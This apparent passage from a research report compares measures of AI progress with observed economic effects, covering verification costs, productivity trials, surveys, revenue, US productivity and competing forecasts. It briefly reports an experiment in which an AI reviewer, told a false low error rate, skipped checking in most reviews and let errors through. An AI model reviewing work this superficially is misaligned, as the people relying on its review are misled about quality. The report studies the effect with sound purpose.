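When the assumed human cost rises from $1,000 to $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon grows more than 27-fold and the ranking of the two models reverses. The comparison also slightly disadvantages the agents, because METR counted their computing costs but not the human contributors' modest computing costs.

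The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR tested only older models, not later releases such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The test also left out people working with AI, even though most researchers use AI that way. METR says people and AI together should outperform either alone if people use AI well, but some of its earlier work found that AI assistance made people less productive.

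### The cost of checking

Few studies measure checking, and forecasters can't easily estimate it from other data. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that the amount of checking needed depends on how novel the work is, what evidence is available, how much the reviewer knows and how serious a mistake would be. The length of the output is a poor guide, since a one-line change to a bank's payment system may need more checking than a 20-page summary of a meeting.

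People or models that review AI's work may also check too little. In a small experiment, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer drafts of which 30% contained errors. When told the error rate was 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, but when told the true rate, it looked something up every time. Under the experiment's assumptions about time, trusting the drafts too much saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of later work, so a survey that recorded only checking time would have shown a gain.

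The same paper recommends reporting checking time, repairs and the cost of running the model separately. It also gives the rule that an employer can skip review after about 3 ÷ q checks in a row without an error, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. An employer who accepts errors in 1% of tasks would need about 300 checks in a row without an error on that kind of work.

AI could make checking much cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues warn that a model used to check another may share its blind spots. The checker would then accept the mistakes the first model tends to make, and the accuracy ceiling would limit the gains from retries.

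### When the human price moves or doesn't exist

A comparison with human work can change when wages change, even if the AI stays the same. When Erol and colleagues replaced American wages with Indian ones, the average cost of a GPQA Diamond answer using o1, with an expert handling its failures, fell from $8.07 to $4.24 because the expert was paid less.

AI may itself change wages. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work and wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce what a person does. The human-relative cost would then approach 1, however cheap AI became, and a forecaster might mistake falling wages for a lack of progress in AI.

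Lower wages also make checking cheaper, which reduces the effect. If wages in the opening example fell by 80%, the person would charge $20, checking would cost $3, and the cost per task completed with AI would fall from $34 to $10. The person would then cost twice as much as AI, down from 2.9 times as much. Forecasters can separate the two causes by reporting both costs in money and repeating the comparison at a fixed base-year wage.

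AI can do some tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do, and some that no person could do. A shop might have AI read all its customer reviews and summarise the complaints about each product. If a person would charge $5,000 and AI does it for $10, the ratio of human cost to AI cost is 500, but the shop hasn't saved $4,990, because it would never have paid a person to do this. If the summary is worth $50 to the shop, the gain is $40. For a task that no person can do at any price, there is no ratio. Forecasters who measure AI only against current human work will overstate the gain from tasks like the review summary and miss the gain from tasks that no person can do.

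## How the measures compare with observed economic effects

If the measures of AI progress track something that matters to an economy, people with newer models should get more done, companies should pay more for AI, and national output per hour should eventually grow faster. In experiments, people work faster with newer models, but the gains are small compared with the growth in the measures. AI companies' revenue is growing several-fold a year, but US productivity growth has not sped up.

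### Experiments with older and newer models

Most experiments on AI at work compare people who have a model with people who don't, so they can't show whether a better model helps more. The economist Ali Merali tested this by randomly giving each worker one of 13 models, or none. In the 2024 version of *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 300 professional translators worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each text took about ten minutes without AI, and translators earned a bonus for every translation that experts graded highly.

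The 2025 version of *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* covered more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, whose tasks took about 26 minutes on average. They earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an expert rated it at least 5 out of 7.

| Effect on | Translators, per tenfold increase in training compute | Consultants, analysts and managers, per tenfold increase in training compute | Consultants, analysts and managers, per year of model progress |
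|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | −12.3% | −6% (not statistically significant) | −8% |
| Quality | +0.18 standard deviations | No change on analytical tasks | – |
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | +16.1% | – | +$0.44 |

These effects are in the expected direction but are much smaller than the changes in the measures. Training compute grew about sixfold a year among the models in the 2025 study, and METR's time horizon has grown at least 3.6-fold a year. A year of model progress saved a consultant about two minutes on a 26-minute task.

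Having a model mattered much more than having a newer one. Access to any of the 13 models raised consultants', analysts' and managers' earnings per minute by 81% before bonuses. If newer models cut task time by 8% a year, raising earnings per minute by another 81% would take about seven years. It could take longer, because part of the 8% may come from having a model at all. Merali placed workers without AI at the start of the timeline, in November 2022.

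The 2025 experiment also compared models working alone with people using them. On analytical tasks, the grades of models working alone rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. But people using AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved the weaker models' answers and made the strongest models' answers worse, even though a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay. A benchmark that tests models alone would have shown rapid progress even though the quality of the finished work didn't change. This may not be true of all work, since translators' grades rose with better models.

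The gains did not clearly extend to tasks that needed several steps and outside tools, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks and by 34 cents a minute on multi-step tasks. A year of model progress cut the time for multi-step tasks by 4.8%. Neither of the multi-step results was statistically significant. However, participants used a text chatbot with limited access to tools, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that can operate the software themselves.

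### Developers with and without AI

METR's first trial with software developers is now mainly of historical interest. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial ran between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%).

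In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the original developers' time by 18% and the new developers' by 4%. Both confidence intervals include zero.

In the original group, AI-assisted tasks went from taking 19% more time than unassisted tasks to taking 18% less, a fall of about 31% in relative task time. Over roughly the same period, the leading time horizon rose from just under an hour to between 3.6 and 5.3 hours. Both measures improved, but two imprecise estimates are not enough to show how much time a longer horizon saves.

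METR considers the newer data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without it. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out tasks like these, where AI cuts the time by 90%, lowers the measured speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some developers struggled to record their time because they did other work while an agent was running. METR believes the true speedup was probably larger than it measured.

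### Why people report larger gains

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and found much larger gains. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The survey also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. By comparison, an 18% saving in time makes someone about 1.2 times as fast.

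People may misjudge how much AI helps them. In the early-2025 trial, developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points on average. METR could check the public work of two of the seven survey respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

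Even accurate answers can differ, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing code changes, at one hour per change. AI halves the time for a code change, so the engineer now writes eight a day instead of four.

The work done in a day before AI would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The work done in a day with AI would have taken 12 hours without it instead of eight, a gain of 50%. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, that value rises by 41%. The three figures differ more when AI speeds up one task much more than another.

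| Measure of the gain | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old mix of tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Value of the work | 41% | 124% |
| Time saved on the new mix of tasks | 50% | 200% |

The same thing happens with price indexes. When a price falls, the saving on what people used to buy is a lower limit on their gain. The saving on what they buy now overstates the gain, because they wouldn't have bought so much at the old price. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI made it quick. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour and report saving a week, although the dashboard adds little to the project.

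METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long people would have needed to do the work in 5,305 transcripts. For seven METR staff, the estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The transcripts cover only tasks that people chose to give to an agent, so the savings don't apply to their whole job.

The amount of code produced is an even less direct measure. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that, if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. AI may write longer code to do the same job, and coding is only part of research.

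Companies often rely on staff surveys to track how much AI speeds up their research. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing of the questions. METR recommends asking managers about the value of their teams' work instead of asking employees how much AI speeds them up.

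The true average gain for these workers may lie between the late-2025 trial's estimate, which is probably too low, and the early-2026 survey's, which is probably too high. That range is wide, and it covers people who are unusually well placed to benefit from AI.

### Adoption and use

Adoption surveys cover far more of the economy than experiments do. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) reports that the share saying yes is rising and is generally higher among larger firms. But a firm where one person used a chatbot to draft a letter counts the same as one that has reorganised around AI. Other surveys suggest that use remains shallow even where many firms report it.

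Chat records can show how deeply AI has spread within an occupation. Somerstep and colleagues matched about 790,000 work-related ChatGPT conversations to the tasks in the O*NET database. They found AI use in at least three quarters of tasks for only 0.4% of occupations, compared with about 4% in a similar study by Anthropic. Use was lower than an AI agent's performance in their tests would suggest. The conversations came from a public collection that includes chats with models as old as GPT-3.5, so they probably understate current use.

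Estimating productivity gains from AI use requires another assumption, that AI speeds up all the work in a task as much as it speeds up the requests people give it. A 2025 study by Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it made those tasks five times as fast. Multiplying 11% by the natural logarithm of 5 gives a productivity gain of about 17% for the economy. METR thinks this is probably too high, because the fivefold speedup applies to the requests people chose to give Claude. For example, the task "prepare reports" may include both quick summaries that AI does in seconds and difficult reports that it hardly helps with.

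The people who adopt AI may also differ from those who gain most from it. Among Merali's translators, the slower half saved 21% of their time for each tenfold increase in compute, while the faster half saved only 5%. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, notes that gains in experiments tend to be largest among less-skilled workers, whereas aggregate data suggest that higher-skilled workers benefit more. One explanation is that skilled workers are more likely to adopt AI. A forecaster who applies the average gain from an experiment to everyone who uses AI could therefore overestimate its effect.

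### Revenue

A company that pays for AI has some reason to think it is worth the money, even after accounting for mistakes, checking and the difficulty of fitting AI into its work. Benchmarks leave out most of these problems. AI revenue also covers every kind of work people buy AI for, including work that no test designer thought of.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of about eightfold in the first part of 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's has been growing three- to fourfold.

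Suppose one company starts with $9 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Some of the faster-growing company's growth may also come from customers who leave its rival.

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, so it can be a poor guide to output when prices fall quickly. If the price of a task falls tenfold and customers buy five times as many, revenue halves while output rises fivefold. The AI companies' 4.7-fold revenue growth implies that output grew about eightfold if we use Zhu's figure for the annual fall in prices (40%), or 61-fold if we use Roodman and Bye's (thirteenfold).

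Subsidies can instead make revenue overstate economic value. Suppose a service costs $100 to provide, is worth $60 to the customer and sells for $50. The sale adds $50 to revenue but uses $40 more in resources than the customer gains, and the customer would not buy the service at its full cost. Fast revenue growth is therefore weaker evidence of lasting economic value when companies are making large losses to win customers.

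Todd argues that prices are more likely to understate AI's value than overstate it, because competition from open models keeps prices low. This is plausible for established uses and certainly true of free chatbots, which bring in no revenue from most users. But some businesses are still paying to find out whether AI helps them, and their spending reflects what they hope to gain.

### US productivity and growth in 2026

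The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. This growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. During the same year, the leading time horizon rose from a few hours to about a working week.

Growth of 2.1% a year is faster than the 1.4% of the decade after 2004 but well below the 3.3% of the boom before it. At this rate, AI is unlikely to have had a very large effect so far. If AI were already adding 1.8 percentage points a year, as in the more optimistic of the two cost-saving forecasts in the opening example, everything else would be adding only 0.3 points. An AI contribution of 0.1 points would be too small to detect. Delays in reorganising work and output missing from the statistics could hide a somewhat larger gain.

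Total output grew faster, at a revised annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter according to the government. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026) attributes the upward revision partly to business investment in AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the data centre proves useful. Soto and colleagues found that AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that its net effect was much smaller in quarters when equipment imports, which GDP excludes, rose sharply.

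Comparing industries is a better way to look for gains from using AI. Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services, than in the other two. But the trends in all three groups had been fairly consistent over time, so the difference could easily have causes other than AI. A widening gap in growth would be better evidence, but not conclusive, because industries also differ in other ways.

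The lack of a clear effect is consistent with the experiments, because speeding up one task adds little to a company's output if everything else takes as long as before. Soto and colleagues describe the economy as still in a "buildout phase", with rapid investment but little sign of broad change in productivity or employment.

### Two readings of the evidence

Forecasters disagree about how long this gap between capability and economic effect will last. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to change more slowly. For example, AI might find promising drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. They see such delays as a reason to study whether trials could be quicker, not as proof that AI will have little effect.

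Kapoor and colleagues rely on tests of long, open-ended tasks and on evidence of how AI spreads through the economy. They see a growing gap between these tasks and ones whose results are easy to verify. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The team plans to repeat such tests as models improve.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws a very different conclusion, mainly from progress on verifiable tasks. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Models could barely solve high-school competition problems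 in 2024, but in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours.

Patel accepts that AI has been much better at proving results than at asking new questions, but argues that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, whereas AI developers mostly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models better, and they can test that directly. If Patel is right, the rejected papers are weaker evidence against the forecast than they seem, because a method can be useful to a developer without making a good paper.

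Patel also cites evidence from inside AI companies. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026, but this measures how much AI they use. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, though this figure depends on what counts as leading. METR's finding that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast is stronger evidence because it concerns the results of the research, but it applies only to well-specified tasks.

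Neither view implies that current models should already have transformed national productivity. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive in ordinary jobs, and rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. The 2.1% figure is therefore not evidence for one view over the other. The views differ on what would happen if AI learned to do AI research. Patel expects expert ability in every other field to follow soon afterwards, while Kapoor and colleagues expect hospitals, courts and companies to remain slow to change even with much better AI.
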